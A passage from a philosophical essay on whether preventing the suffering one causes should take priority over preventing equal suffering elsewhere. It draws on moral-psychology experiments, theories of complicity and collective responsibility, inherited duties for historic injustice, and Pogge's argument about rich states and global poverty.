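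Rosa couldn't afford both fuel and the clinic, but a person who swaps chicken for beans will usually have more money to give. Barry and Cullity point out that people who pollute for fun can often find a less polluting kind of fun and give away what they save, and meat eaters have a similar option. They may be unwilling to do both, however. FarmKind cites research in which people thought changing their diet would be much harder than donating. If someone really won't change her diet, an impartialist and Stefánsson would both recommend the donation, and few vegans would want her to keep the money.

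It is then an empirical question whether such a campaign does more good by raising money than harm by putting people off changing their diet. FarmKind thinks a provocative headline would sway very few people who were seriously considering changing their diet. It estimates that the campaign raised between $16,692 and $59,262, or $0.82 to $3.27 for each dollar spent, and doesn't consider this an exciting result.

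FarmKind also describes donating as a form of reparations for meat that people have already eaten. It admits that the money can't help the animals they ate. Because those animals are dead, the donor has no surviving victims to put ahead of other animals, so she can give wherever the money prevents the most suffering. She has as much reason to do so if she has since become a vegan.

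## What people judge, and whether the judgments can be trusted

Many arguments for giving priority to preventing harm we cause start from a judgment about a case, such as that the poisoner should go to the teapot while strangers drown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most writers on doing and allowing harm have relied on their own intuitions or their readers'. Psychologists and economists have asked larger groups related questions. We can learn from their results whether other people share these judgments, and sometimes what produces them.

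### The runaway cart

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland (2014), in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, ran three experiments about a cart that rolls down a hill and injures a man called Tom. For each, they recruited 240 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read one of eight short stories, so each story had 30 readers. In four stories, another man, John, knows that Tom will be hurt and could easily avoid it. He either pushes the cart, puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape, removes a rock that would have stopped the cart, or fails to put a rock in its path. In the other four, he does the same things but doesn't know about the danger and couldn't be expected to.

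Participants in the first experiment had to describe the story as a case of "doing harm" or "allowing harm". In the second they could also choose "enabling harm". In the third they rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom. In each pair of figures below, the first is for the John who knew and the second is for the John who didn't.

| What John does | "Doing", out of two choices | "Enabling", out of three choices | Should compensate (1 to 7) |
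|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 83% / 57% | 13% / 53% | 6.2 / 4.9 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | 60% / 40% | 53% / 77% | 6.0 / 2.6 |
| Removes the rock | 63% / 20% | 37% / 63% | 5.9 / 2.5 |
| Fails to place a rock | 10% / 7% | 20% / 17% | 4.3 / 2.6 |

The compensation ratings bear most directly on priority. Participants thought that a man who innocently pushed the cart owed Tom much more than one who innocently failed to stop it. This fits Unruh's view that the woman who mistook arsenic for sugar still has a special obligation to the tea drinker, and it counts against the idea that only wrongdoers have such obligations. But participants thought that a man who innocently removed a rock owed no more than one who innocently failed to place one. If you had taken a plank from the path without knowing that it covered glass, they would presumably expect you to compensate Ben no more than a passer-by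 would have to. They might still think you should warn him first once you knew, since a warning would prevent the injury and take almost no effort.

In these stories, only Tom needs John's help. A participant who answered 7 wanted Tom to get some of John's money, but may not have wanted Tom to get it before a stranger with the same injury. The ratings are therefore evidence that people accept a duty of repair, but they don't measure the priority factor k.

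### Whether blame comes first

Far more people called John's push "doing harm" when he knew about Tom, although the movement was the same. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*, had already found in two experiments that people are more likely to describe behaviour as doing, and less likely to describe it as allowing, if they think it morally bad. Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues found something similar about doctors in 2020. According to an extract on the blog Ethical Psychology (2022), whether people saw a doctor as "killing" a patient or merely "enabling" the death depended on whether the patient had consented, not on whether the doctor gave a lethal injection or withheld treatment. Knobe and Fraser argue in *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008) that moral judgments can even affect what people say caused an outcome.

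These findings raise a worry about circularity. If we call a harm our own doing because we already blame ourselves for it, calling it ours is no independent reason to deal with it first. In the second cart experiment, for example, just over half of participants said that John "enabled" harm when he innocently pushed the cart, although nothing came between his push and Tom's injury. Barry and Øverland's own theory would clearly count this as doing harm. Some participants may have chosen "enabling" because it sounded milder. That possibility also weakens the evidence that ordinary people have a distinct third category in mind.

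Judgments about causation also influence blame. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference between actions and omissions affects moral judgment mainly by affecting how far people think the agent caused the outcome. In *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found that an agent's intentions affected whether people thought an act was wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects affected whether they called it a killing. They conclude that people don't base their judgment of whether an act is wrong on whether they classify it as a killing. If so, circularity is less of a threat, but we also learn less about morality from what people call a killing.

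A sensible precaution is to rely mainly on cases in which the agent is blameless, such as the innocent push and the broken glass (provided you were carrying the bottle carefully).

### Aversion to acting, and seeing both options

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) studied which feelings lead people to condemn harm. In four experiments with moral dilemmas, people's aversion to the action predicted their condemnation better than their emotional response to the victim's suffering did. In a fifth experiment, the researchers varied both the action and the expected suffering, and each had a large effect of its own. They suggest that we may judge what others do by imagining how it would feel to do it ourselves.

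Squeamishness could help explain why it seems so much worse for the poisoner to drive over the person on the mountain path than to let five people drink her tea, since driving over someone is horrible to imagine and stopping the car is not. But it doesn't explain a preference for Anna over Ben, because shouting to either would feel the same. An impartialist therefore needs another way to explain away the priority of rescuing our own victims.

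The way researchers present the options may matter more. *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* reports two studies in which people judged policies that either knowingly damaged a resource to limit a greater harm or allowed the greater harm to happen. When people considered a harmful policy on its own, their approval depended partly on how strongly they endorsed moral rules. When they considered both policies together, their approval depended on the total harm, but not on whether a policy caused harm or allowed it.

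That is a problem for anyone who thinks k is large, because deciding between Anna and Ben means considering two options together. Perhaps people treat the cause of a harm as important only until they see what they would give up by acting on it. But damaging a resource differs from injuring a person, and these policies involved starting a harm rather than choosing which of two harms to stop. Hanna and Unruh also considered both options together when they judged that the poisoner should leave the strangers in the pond.

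### What people would pay to save seals

Economists have compared equal losses with different causes. Bulte, Gerking and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems on stated WTP* (willingness to pay), asked people in the Netherlands whether they would pay to protect the seals of the Wadden Sea. *Hoeveel is de zeehond ons waard?*, a 2002 article for Dutch economists by two of the researchers, published in ESB, describes the survey of a representative panel of more than 2,000 households. Some respondents read that a virus threatened the seals, others that rising seas due to climate change did, and others that drilling for oil and gas did. Each then accepted or refused a single price between 10 and 120 guilders.

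On average, people would pay 34 guilders (about €15) more to protect the seals from climate change than from the virus, and 68 guilders (about €31) more to protect them from drilling. The researchers call the extra amount people would pay to prevent human-caused harm the "outrage effect". The wording of the question made a bigger difference than replacing the virus with climate change. People offered roughly 40 guilders more when the question was purely hypothetical than when the researchers reminded them that they couldn't spend the money twice, or told them that the survey might lead to a tax.

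Other research gives the outrage effect some support. Nobel, Lizin and colleagues (2020), in *Are biodiversity losses valued differently when they are caused by human activities?*, report that Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors found a similar effect in 1993 and 1994. Nobel and colleagues also pooled 159 estimates from 62 publications of what people would pay to preserve species and habitats they don't use themselves. Of these, 140 concerned policies that addressed only human impacts, leaving 19 for comparison. They conclude only that the amounts "may be larger" when a policy addresses human impacts.

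A more recent survey found that the cause of a loss had no effect on how much people would pay to prevent it. For a master's thesis, *Hangt de niet-gebruikswaarde van biodiversiteitsverlies af van de oorzaak?*, Bouchet and Daniëls (2021) asked 308 people about a fire in a Belgian forest known for its hyacinths, with five possible causes ranging from purely natural ones to arson. Respondents considered human-caused losses more serious, but the average amount they would give to prevent the fire was between €34.56 and €38.90 whatever the cause, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Unlike the Dutch respondents, each of them considered all the causes, which may have made them concentrate on the loss itself. The researchers also used a much smaller sample, recruited through social media.

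These averages may hide a difference, because Bouchet and Daniëls left out people who refused to pay for any reason except being unable to afford it. For preventing the fire, this left 108 people in the analysis of the natural cause but only 69 in that of arson. Some of those who refused may have thought the arsonist should pay. Bouchet and Daniëls cite earlier research in which people who found a human-caused loss more serious also felt more strongly that someone should pay to put it right.

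### "Caused by people" and "caused by me"

The outrage effect is not evidence for giving priority to the harms we cause. That priority would give a Dutch schoolteacher with no connection to an oil company no more reason to protect seals from its drilling than from a virus. If she offers more money because of the drilling, she seems to think that wrongdoing matters to everyone, which is an agent-neutral concern. Steuwer thought it all right to toss a coin between stopping a villain's trolley and stopping one that broke loose by itself. Many of the Dutch respondents might disagree, since they would pay more to undo harms caused by other people than harms caused by nature.

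We can use the seal survey to roughly separate the two ideas. Almost everyone contributes to climate change, including the survey's respondents, while the researchers attributed the drilling to a small group with a financial motive. If people cared most about preventing their own harms, we might expect them to offer the most for protection from climate change. They offered more for protection from drilling, and Bulte and colleagues found no support for the hypothesis that "moral responsibility" affects what people will pay. The comparison is imperfect because the Dutch state also profits from gas, so taxpayers may feel implicated in the drilling. Each respondent's share of the warming is also tiny, so even a k of 4 would hardly change how much she should offer.

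Bouchet and Daniëls asked respondents directly how responsible they felt, on a five-point scale. Respondents felt most responsible for a fire due to human-made climate change, but didn't offer more to prevent it than to prevent a natural fire. Among people given the same version of the survey, those who felt more responsible clearly offered more in only one of the five versions about preventing a fire, where each extra point on the scale went with about €7.70 more. But the average rating was only 2 out of 5, so few respondents can have thought of the fire as their own doing.

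Guilt might have more influence when people really believe that they or their group did the damage. Bouchet and Daniëls describe research by Ferguson and Branscombe (2010), who found that collective guilt helps explain why beliefs about the causes and effects of global warming make people more willing to help limit it. Guilt is closer to the priority than outrage is, because people who feel guilty belong to the group they blame. But guilt could make someone more helpful in general without making her prefer her own victims. To tell, we would have to see whom she helps when someone she didn't harm needs the same help just as badly.

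### The 600 lives

Even if most people agree with Hanna about the teapot, their agreement may come from a bias. The best-known argument for this starts from an experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Participants chose between two plans for treating a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first plan would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 per cent chose the first plan. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first plan, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first plan, although both groups had the same options.

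Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people mind a loss more than missing an equal gain. The wording can change what people compare an outcome with, and so whether it looks like a loss. If 200 of 600 people survive, that is a gain of 200 lives compared with everyone dying, but a loss of 400 compared with everyone living.

The philosophers Tamara Horowitz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong have discussed what this means for doing and allowing. The sceptical argument runs as follows:

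1. People mind losses more than missed gains, and which of the two they see can depend on mere wording.
2. They tend to see a harm that somebody does as a loss for the victim, and a harm that somebody allows as a missed gain.
3. This would make doing harm seem worse even if there were no moral difference.
4. So the fact that doing harm seems worse is little evidence that it is worse.

We can make a similar argument about Anna and Ben. Compared with a world in which you had stayed at home, Anna's cut is a loss, while Ben only misses a gain. The preference for Anna may just be the ordinary tendency to mind losses more than missed gains.

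Yet that is only one of three natural comparisons. If we compare the outcome with how the two are now, both stand to lose sound feet. If we compare it with what will happen unless you shout, both will be cut, so a warning is a gain for either. Loss aversion favours Anna only if we compare the outcome with a world without you, which already treats your contribution as special. It might explain why the preference for Anna is strong, but not why we chose that comparison.

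### Kamm's and Colombo's replies

Kamm describes a case in which everyone is healthy and stands to lose their life. Poisonous snakes will reach a town in a few hours and kill everyone who hasn't had an antidote. You are driving five people to hospital to get it, but another person is blocking the road, and you can get there in time only by driving over him. It still seems wrong to drive on, so the difference between losses and missed gains can't be the only reason we object to killing. That difference could still make the objection stronger than it should be, and the size of k depends on how strong such objections are.

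Her other reply is that the starting point is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, however the question is worded, except where something else would have brought about the same harm. This works well for the person on the road, who will live if you don't intervene. It is harder to apply to Anna, because Kamm doesn't specify when we should imagine the agent not intervening. Anna would be safe if you hadn't carried a bottle along the path this morning, but, like Ben, she will be cut if you don't intervene now. We therefore have to decide which moment counts before we can use Kamm's rule to tell whether the preference for Anna is an effect of framing.

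Camilla Colombo objected in 2018 that Kamm's reply works only for people who already accept a particular account of doing and allowing. Colombo still thinks the intuitions may be reliable in general, even if wording sways them in borderline cases. *Doing, Allowing, Framing* (Colombo 2024) treats the distinction as a rule of thumb that helps us identify agents who are especially responsible for a harm. According to the Encyclopedia, Colombo considers it reliable in standard cases but less so in unusual or underdescribed ones.

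If Colombo is right, we should trust our judgments about spilled glass and careless drivers more than our judgments about Two Buttons, where the agent starts a reaction to undo her own earlier act and then wonders whether to stop it. But the cases philosophers use to estimate k are mostly unusual, such as a choice between a poisoned teapot and a pond full of strangers. The heuristic could also be useful without supporting any priority for the suffering we cause. An impartialist can agree that people who cause a harm are usually well placed to stop it, and think we learned to respond to causation for that reason.

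### What such evidence can show

Even if nine people in ten would warn Anna first, the tenth could be right. Surveys are more useful for checking claims about what people find intuitive. Hanna argues that deontologists have to account for the intuitive verdict about the pond. They would have much less to account for if most people preferred to save the strangers. The results matter less to someone like Rachels, who is willing to reject common opinion.

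Learning what causes a judgment discredits it only if the cause has nothing to do with whether the judgment is true. Wording is such a cause, because an outcome in which 400 people die is equally bad whether it is described by how many die or how many are saved. Causation is different. Cushman and Young trace moral judgments about actions and omissions to judgments about what caused the harm, but a defender of priority can reply that our moral judgments should depend on what caused the harm. An impartialist will deny this, but she needs a moral argument against it. Her own belief that equal pains have equal claims presumably has a psychological explanation too.

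A more direct experiment would tell several groups about the poisoner, with two, five, twenty or a hundred strangers in the pond, depending on the group. The number at which half the participants send her to the pond would be a rough estimate of k. Researchers could then change one detail at a time. If people sent her to the pond for two strangers when somebody else had poisoned the teapot, but only for twenty when she had done it herself, they would be responding to her own part in the harm and not just to human wrongdoing. But if the number fell from twenty to three when the strangers were described as people who "will die" instead of people she "could save", we should have little confidence in a k of twenty.

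## Communities: members, successors and beneficiaries

The poisoner acts alone and is the same person in the afternoon as in the morning. When a council, a company or a village causes suffering, it is less obvious who the agent is, or whether that agent still exists. We need to know this to say whether the group should deal with that harm before equal suffering elsewhere.

### When a group lets itself do harm

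Unruh gives two conditions for letting oneself do harm. First, the agent's behaviour must be able to make a difference to the outcome. One person presumably can't make a perceptible difference to the world's carbon emissions, for example, but the countries that signed the Kyoto Protocol can. Second, the agent must persist over time, so that we can identify whoever fails to intervene now as the agent that did the harm.

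Unruh illustrates the second condition with a city council that bought cheap, faulty rail switches years ago. If the council doesn't replace them and trolleys run out of control, it will have let itself do harm. An interest group that could have pressured the council but didn't may have allowed harm, but it did not let itself do harm, provided it had no part in buying the switches.

Suppose the switches will injure ten people this year, and loose rocks above a path outside the city will injure ten others just as badly. The council had nothing to do with the rocks, and it can afford to deal with only one of these dangers. If preventing the harm we cause takes priority, the council should replace the switches. The interest group, which has time for one campaign, has no such reason to prefer the switches. It might still choose them because the council will be easier to persuade.

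The council remains the same agent when its members change, as does the government that funded coal-fired power stations. Unruh suggests that the inhabitants of a village, and perhaps even "Millennials" or the global affluent, may also count as agents over time. Millennials are a doubtful case because they have no budget and no way of making decisions together, so it is hard to see how they could prioritize preventing one harm over preventing another.

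How we describe the agent also matters. The present councillors, considered alone, may seem to have done enough by buying no more faulty switches, but if the agent is the council, the old switches are still its doing. Unruh makes the same point about generations that keep their own emissions low.

### From the group to its members

If replacing the switches costs £100,000 and the city has 20,000 taxpayers, each might pay £5. The priority factor k then affects how the council spends its budget, and the taxpayers don't each need their own k. This avoids part of the difficulty of the three men who pushed a car over a cliff, because we can divide the bill among people without dividing the extra weight. But if the council refuses to act and residents start a collection, each resident has to decide whether she has more reason to give her £5 to replacing the switches than to making the path safe.

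One answer is that it depends on what she contributed. Suppose the councillors voted for the cheap switches by nine to two. Six votes would have been enough, so no single vote made a difference, just as no one man's push did. If people are accountable only when their own act made a difference, none of the nine is accountable for the purchase.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz rejects that result. Under his Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, I am accountable for a harm when I intentionally participate in it, "independently of the actual difference I make". If you buy the wine for a picnic and I buy the cheese, each of us can say that *we* had a picnic. Likewise, each of the nine councillors can say that *we* bought the switches. Gardner thinks that accomplices do make a difference, through what the main wrongdoers do. Gardner's view fits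 a salesman who talked the council into the purchase better than it fits the ninth councillor to vote for it.

People often say that they were only doing their job. Kutz imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some go into land mines. Kutz thinks the engineer is complicit because he keeps working with the company, even if he is sceptical about its aims. Kutz also argues that a pacifist doing research for the military can't plausibly keep believing that she only works in the lab. Pauer-Studer objects that people who are good at deceiving themselves may do so easily. She would ask whether the employee's account of her role is coherent, given her organisation's rules and aims. Lawson (2013) extends blame to everyone who *knowingly* participates, which would include a clerk who paid for the switches knowing they were faulty.

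Another question is whether participants should help their own victims first. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, thinks that people who took part in the firebombing of Dresden but had no effect on the number killed still have a permanent moral connection to it that someone at home in Iowa did not have. This connection requires regret, memory, confession, self-scrutiny and perhaps support for peace with Germany. Most of these don't compete with helping strangers, since an airman could remember the dead of Dresden and give his savings to earthquake victims. But if he had one food parcel to send, and a family in Dresden was as hungry as a family elsewhere, his part in the raid would seem a good enough reason to break the tie and send it to Dresden. It is less clear that he should help one family in Dresden instead of three hungry families elsewhere because of a raid that would have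 killed as many people without him.

The people who took part may also be unable to pay for all the damage. Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, proposes dividing the costs of a state's duties by tracing each duty to its source, and "topping up" any shortfall from other sources, such as benefit, association or capacity. In the council's case, if those who chose the switches can fairly pay only £10,000, the other £90,000 might come from passengers who enjoyed lower fares or residents who can easily afford it. A resident who pays only because she is wealthy has no special tie to the people the switches endanger. She is helping the council meet its duty, and if the council won't act, she may as well pay for the path instead.

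### Young's social connection model

The people who make, sell and buy a shirt have never met to make decisions together. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) describes one supply chain in which the American retailer J.C. Penney buys clothes through an importer, which deals with an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hires a contractor, who uses many smaller factories, and these send some of the work to people's homes. J.C. Penney has over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries, and nobody can trace a particular worker's exhaustion to a particular customer.

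Under Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares responsibility for remedying it. She contrasts this with a liability model, which she reserves for people such as factory managers who break labour laws.

- Liability singles out culprits and so tends to clear everyone else. On Young's model, punishing a manager who has workers beaten does not absolve the companies and shoppers.
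- Liability treats a harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state. Young questions what people consider normal, such as clothing companies' spending more on advertising than on decent conditions for workers.
- Liability mainly looks back to a finished event in order to punish someone or compensate the victim, while Young mainly looks forward to changing a process that is still going on.
- Each participant is personally responsible in part, but nobody can isolate her part.
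- People can meet the responsibility only by acting together, since one shopper's boycott won't change the factories.

Young thinks the workers share this responsibility, because they have the strongest interest in better conditions and know most about them. It is therefore very different from a debt, since the workers can hardly owe themselves compensation. The word "responsibility" is also easy to misunderstand here, and Young stresses that she isn't blaming anyone for the structures.

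Young rejects the view that our duty is simply "to minimize suffering, wherever it occurs", because she thinks obligations of justice arise from social connections and not from common humanity alone. Someone who buys shirts therefore has a reason to help garment workers that she doesn't have to help equally miserable people with whom she has no such connection, but it is a reason to change how the industry works. If the buyer has £50, she could support a campaign for better ventilation in the factories, treat a former garment worker whose lungs are damaged, or treat a farmer who has the same disease from natural dust. Young's model favours the campaign. Someone who thinks we answer first for our own harms would choose the former worker over the farmer, but Young's model doesn't clearly do so, because it doesn't include a duty to compensate people for past harm.

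The model also doesn't determine how large k should be. Young admits that most of us contribute to too many injustices to work on them all, and she leaves open how we should divide our limited time and money. But she says people with more power to change a process have more responsibility for it. If the shopper chose which injustices to work on by how much she could change, she would reason much as an impartialist does, except that she would consider only the injustices she is connected with.

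### Miller's six connections

The political philosopher David Miller starts from the victims. He argues that we must hold some person or group responsible for remedying their suffering, because it is "morally intolerable" (quoted in Brooks) to let it continue when somebody could remedy it. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he uses six connections, listed by Dzah, to decide who that should be. One is outcome responsibility, which a review for the Carnegie Council explains as responsibility for the results of one's decisions and actions.

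To see how the six can conflict, imagine a poor village whose tannery pollutes a river and makes people downstream ill. A rich town in the next valley has nothing to do with the tannery.

| Connection | What it means | Whom it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | contributing to the harm | the village |
| Outcome responsibility | the harm results from one's own decisions | the village |
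| Moral responsibility | deserving blame for the harm | the village, if it knew and had a reasonable alternative |
| Benefit | gaining from what caused the harm | the village |
| Capacity | being able to remedy the harm | the town |
| Community | having ties with the victims, such as a shared nationality | whichever has such ties |

According to Dzah, Miller weighs these connections equally. That can't mean that the village loses because the count of connections is four to one. Brooks reports in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations* that, for Miller, "there is no algorithm" for settling conflicts between the connections, and we must rely on our intuitions about their relative importance.

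If cleaning the river costs £20,000, the 200 villagers would have to pay £100 each and go hungry, while the town's 20,000 residents could pay £1 each and hardly notice. But Ballivian's *The Capacity to Aid* quotes Miller's remark that capacity blends effectiveness with cost, and these can point to different groups. The villagers may be the only people who can change how the tannery treats its hides, though they are the least able to pay for it. The obvious solution is for the town to pay and the village to do the work.

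Brooks objects in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that Miller's theory may leave states that are causally and morally responsible for suffering with no duty to remedy it. The same objection might apply to the village if the town pays for everything. Perhaps the village's poverty only postpones its duty, so that if it ever becomes rich, it should repay the town.

Miller's question of which agent should deal with a given harm is also different from the question of which harm a given agent should deal with first. Even if the town ought to help the tannery's victims, they have no special claim on it. If natural arsenic is making as many people just as ill in a third valley, and the town has only £20,000 to spend, it may as well choose between the two groups by tossing a coin.

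The village has a special reason to clean the river first, but the hunger this would cause among its own people may count against it. If the treatment would prevent 100 weeks of illness and cause 300 equally bad weeks of hunger, k would have to be above 3 to justify the treatment. Someone who accepted a k of 4 for the poisoner might hesitate to apply it here, especially because the hungry would include children who had no say in the tannery.

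Ties of community can compete with the priority too. Miller thinks we have an extra reason to search for a missing child if the child is our own, and an extra reason to help people of our own nation. Brooks argues that if Miller is right, a shared religion or profession can matter in the same way. On Brooks's reading, nationality counts when choosing between people in similar need but is no "trump card". If the villagers share a religion with the arsenic victims, they may therefore have a tie-breaking reason to help those victims, which competes with their reason to prevent the harm they cause themselves.

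Iwaki points out in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* that, in a complicated economy, it is next to impossible to work out how much each person or company has contributed to a harm or gained from it. It may be much easier to find out what each can do about it. Iwaki suggests that people could agree, through global democratic forums, to divide the work by capacity while still accepting that their connection to the harm strengthens their duty. Causal responsibility would then affect how urgent the task is, but no one would have to calculate exact shares.

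### When successors inherit a duty

The people who caused a harm may die while others still suffer from it. Butt (2024), in *Contemporary Rights and Duties of Apology for Historic Injustice*, distinguishes three ways people alive today could have a duty to put it right.

On a *Same Identity* account, the original wrongdoer still exists. In 1838 the college that is now Georgetown University received support from the sale of slaves, and the university may owe something to their descendants because it is the same institution. If some descendants are suffering because of that sale, the university, like the council with its old switches, has a special reason to help them before others in equal need.

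On a *Transmission* account, heirs take over a duty along with an estate. Butt thinks it would be unfair to make anyone inherit a net debt without her consent. So if a man owed £300 for the treatment of someone he injured, and left his niece £1,000, she should pay the £300. If he left her only £200, she should pay £200, and after that the victim has no more claim on her than anyone else in equal pain. People who move to the city with the faulty switches might similarly take on its obligations by choosing to live there, but people born there did not choose to.

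On *expansion* accounts, later people have their own duty because of how they are related to the lasting effects of an injustice. Some philosophers argue, for example, that failing to put an injustice right is itself an injustice, so a group that never makes amends keeps creating new victims. This works well for a group that already had a duty to make amends, but it doesn't explain how a new group could acquire one, because failing to repair something is wrong only if you ought to have repaired it.

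Alasia Nuti's theory, which Butt discusses in *What Structural Injustice Theory Leaves Out*, concerns injustices that began long ago and that people still reproduce in a changed form. One of her examples is the stereotype of African Americans as criminals, which helps explain police violence against them. People who perpetuate such a stereotype are contributing to a present harm, so they have a special reason to stop even if they inherited nothing.

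Once the original wrongdoers and victims are dead, Nuti thinks only continuing injustices of this kind create obligations of justice. Otherwise, she argues, we would have as much reason to worry about Louis IX's crusade against Tunis in 1270 as about French colonialism in the Caribbean. Butt disagrees. He imagines a historian discovering that a man executed over a century ago was framed for murder. The man had no children, and the descendants of his distant relatives are doing well, but Butt thinks we may still owe it to him to clear his name.

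Their disagreement matters less to whether preventing the suffering we cause takes priority, because clearing the man's name relieves nobody's pain. Butt takes a similar case from the philosopher Andrew I. Cohen. In 1889 a New York policeman, Patrick Lavin, beat a janitor called Casper Pfost to death. When Lavin's great-great-grandson traced one of Pfost's descendants in 2014, the descendant had never heard of the killing, so whatever the Lavins owe the Pfosts, it isn't relief from suffering. Butt also concedes that a government agency with a fixed budget might sensibly spend all of it on injustices that still do harm.

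### Whether benefiting is enough

People can gain from a wrong that they neither committed nor could have prevented. Say a mining company knowingly poisoned some wells and left its profits to a nearby town whose residents had nothing to do with the mine. The town used the money to build a swimming pool worth £50 to each resident. People who drank from the wells are still ill, and others elsewhere are equally ill from natural arsenic.

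Butt argues that innocent beneficiaries of a wrong can owe its victims compensation. Robert Goodin also thinks they should give up their gains, but would allow the money to go to whoever needs it most. Only Butt's view gives the people who drank from the wells priority over the arsenic victims. Carl Knight and Robert Huseby would treat the pool as one piece of good luck among many. They base claims on how badly off people are through no fault of their own, so both groups of patients have an equal claim.

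Butt replies that wrongful harms are especially urgent. He adds that more people accept duties to repair wrongs than a general duty to even out luck, and that a private person or a charity may have the first kind of duty without the second. He cites experiments by Lindauer and Barry (2017), which suggest that more people think innocent beneficiaries have special duties to victims of injustice than to victims of bad luck.

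Gaining from a harm doesn't seem to be enough to give its victims priority if nobody did wrong. A roofer who earns an extra £500 after a storm may feel that she should help people who lost their homes, but few of us would say they must come before people made homeless by a fire. A group can also have a special duty to stop a harm without gaining from it. If the council had lost money on its cheap switches, it would have just as much reason to replace them.

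If benefiting from a wrong creates a priority, the size of the benefit presumably limits it. Each resident would owe the first £50 to the people who drank from the wells, and could then treat both groups of patients alike. Accepting this priority would mean giving up the idea that only suffering we caused can come first, because the residents did not cause this suffering.

Butt argues that such duties needn't leave less for anyone else, since people may give money to put right a particular wrong when they would never have given it to strangers. An impartialist can welcome that money. But if the residents had already decided to give £50 each to treat the sick, every pound they give to the people from the wells leaves a pound less for the arsenic victims.

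## States: poverty, climate damage and refugees

A state can start a war, subsidise coal or seal a border, and so cause more suffering than almost any individual could. It can also afford to prevent a great deal of suffering that it had no part in. How it should divide its money between preventing the suffering it causes and preventing other suffering depends partly on facts that governments dispute, such as how much they are helping to keep other countries poor.

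### Whether rich states harm the global poor

In two imaginary countries, Orsa and Tamar, dirty water makes the same number of children ill. In Orsa, generals have seized power and spend the country's oil money on weapons. Tamar has an honest government but poor soil and nothing to sell. A rich state buys Orsa's oil, has no dealings with Tamar, and can afford to pipe clean water to only one of them. If the philosopher Thomas Pogge is right, piping water to Orsa would be closer to repairing harm that the rich state helped cause by buying the oil, though most people would call it aid in either country.

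Pogge argued in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that rich states harm the global poor by upholding unjust international rules. Under one such rule, which he calls the resource privilege, whoever controls a country can sell its oil, however they came to power, and other states will treat the buyer as the rightful owner. Under another, the borrowing privilege, the same rulers can take out loans that later governments must repay. Both privileges make it more tempting to seize power and easier to keep it. Since rich states do most to shape and enforce such rules, Pogge thinks they are breaking a duty not to harm, and not merely failing to be generous.

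Whether states' common rules harm anyone depends on what we compare them with. Suppose 30 per cent of people in poor countries went hungry a century ago and 10 per cent do now. Suppose also that 20 per cent would go hungry now if states had no common rules, and 4 per cent would under the best rules states could realistically adopt.

| Baseline | Hungry on that baseline | Effect of the present rules (10% hungry) |
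|---|---|---|
| The past | 30% | benefit |
| No common rules | 20% | benefit |
| The best feasible rules | 4% | harm |

Pogge's baseline is closest to the last one. He thinks rules harm people if they foreseeably leave many without what human rights guarantee when other feasible rules would not. Mathias Risse replied in *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?* (2005) that the global order has brought the poor large gains compared with the past. Pogge's defenders can answer that a factory that halves its poisonous waste is still poisoning people. But this answer assumes that the rules produce hunger as the factory produces waste, and Risse doubts that they do.

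In *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?* (2005), Alan Patten objected that Pogge stretches the idea of harm to cover failures to help. The best feasible rules might include a tax on rich states to pay for Tamar's water. On Pogge's account, rich states would then be harming Tamar's children by not adopting the tax, even though not giving people money is a standard example of allowing harm. The children of both Orsa and Tamar would count as victims of rich states, so the priority of own harms would give those states no reason to favour either group.

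Combining Pogge's argument with the priority therefore requires a narrower idea of harm, such as Woollard's. The state's oil payments are part of a sequence of events that keeps the generals in power, and no similar sequence connects the state to the wells in Tamar. Barry and Øverland, whose *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016) defends the contribution principle, would ask whether the state does harm or only enables it. Paying the generals for oil seems closer to enabling, because they choose to neglect the water, whereas a state that had polluted Orsa's wells itself would clearly have done harm. If k is 2 for harm that a state enables, the state should choose Orsa unless the same money would protect more than twice as many children in Tamar.

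The state could also stop buying the oil. That would end its part in what the generals do next, but children who are already ill would still need clean water, and the generals might find another buyer.

### When it is unclear who caused the poverty

Orsa is an unusually clear case. Economists disagree about how far farm subsidies, patents or old debts explain why a particular place is poor. In such disputed cases, we know that the children are ill and are unsure only whether our state contributed, whereas the agent in Unruh's case of the powder that may have been sugar doesn't know whether anyone is in danger.

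That makes the uncertainty easier to handle. If p is the probability that the state caused the illness, each unit of suffering should count as k with probability p and as 1 otherwise, which comes to

p × k + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 + p(k − 1)

If k is 4 and there is a 30 per cent chance that the state is responsible, the children's suffering counts 1.9 times as much as a stranger's. If the chance is only 5 per cent, it counts 1.15 times as much. It never counts less than a stranger's, so a government can't use weak evidence about causes as an excuse for ignoring the children altogether.

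A government may be unsure whether it has harmed people in acute need. In *Applying the Contribution Principle* (2005), Christian Barry argued that we should be willing to err in favour of such people rather than wait for proof. If we wrongly deny that we harmed them, they may lose their lives, while the rich lose only money if they pay by mistake. Criminal courts, by contrast, demand proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is especially bad.

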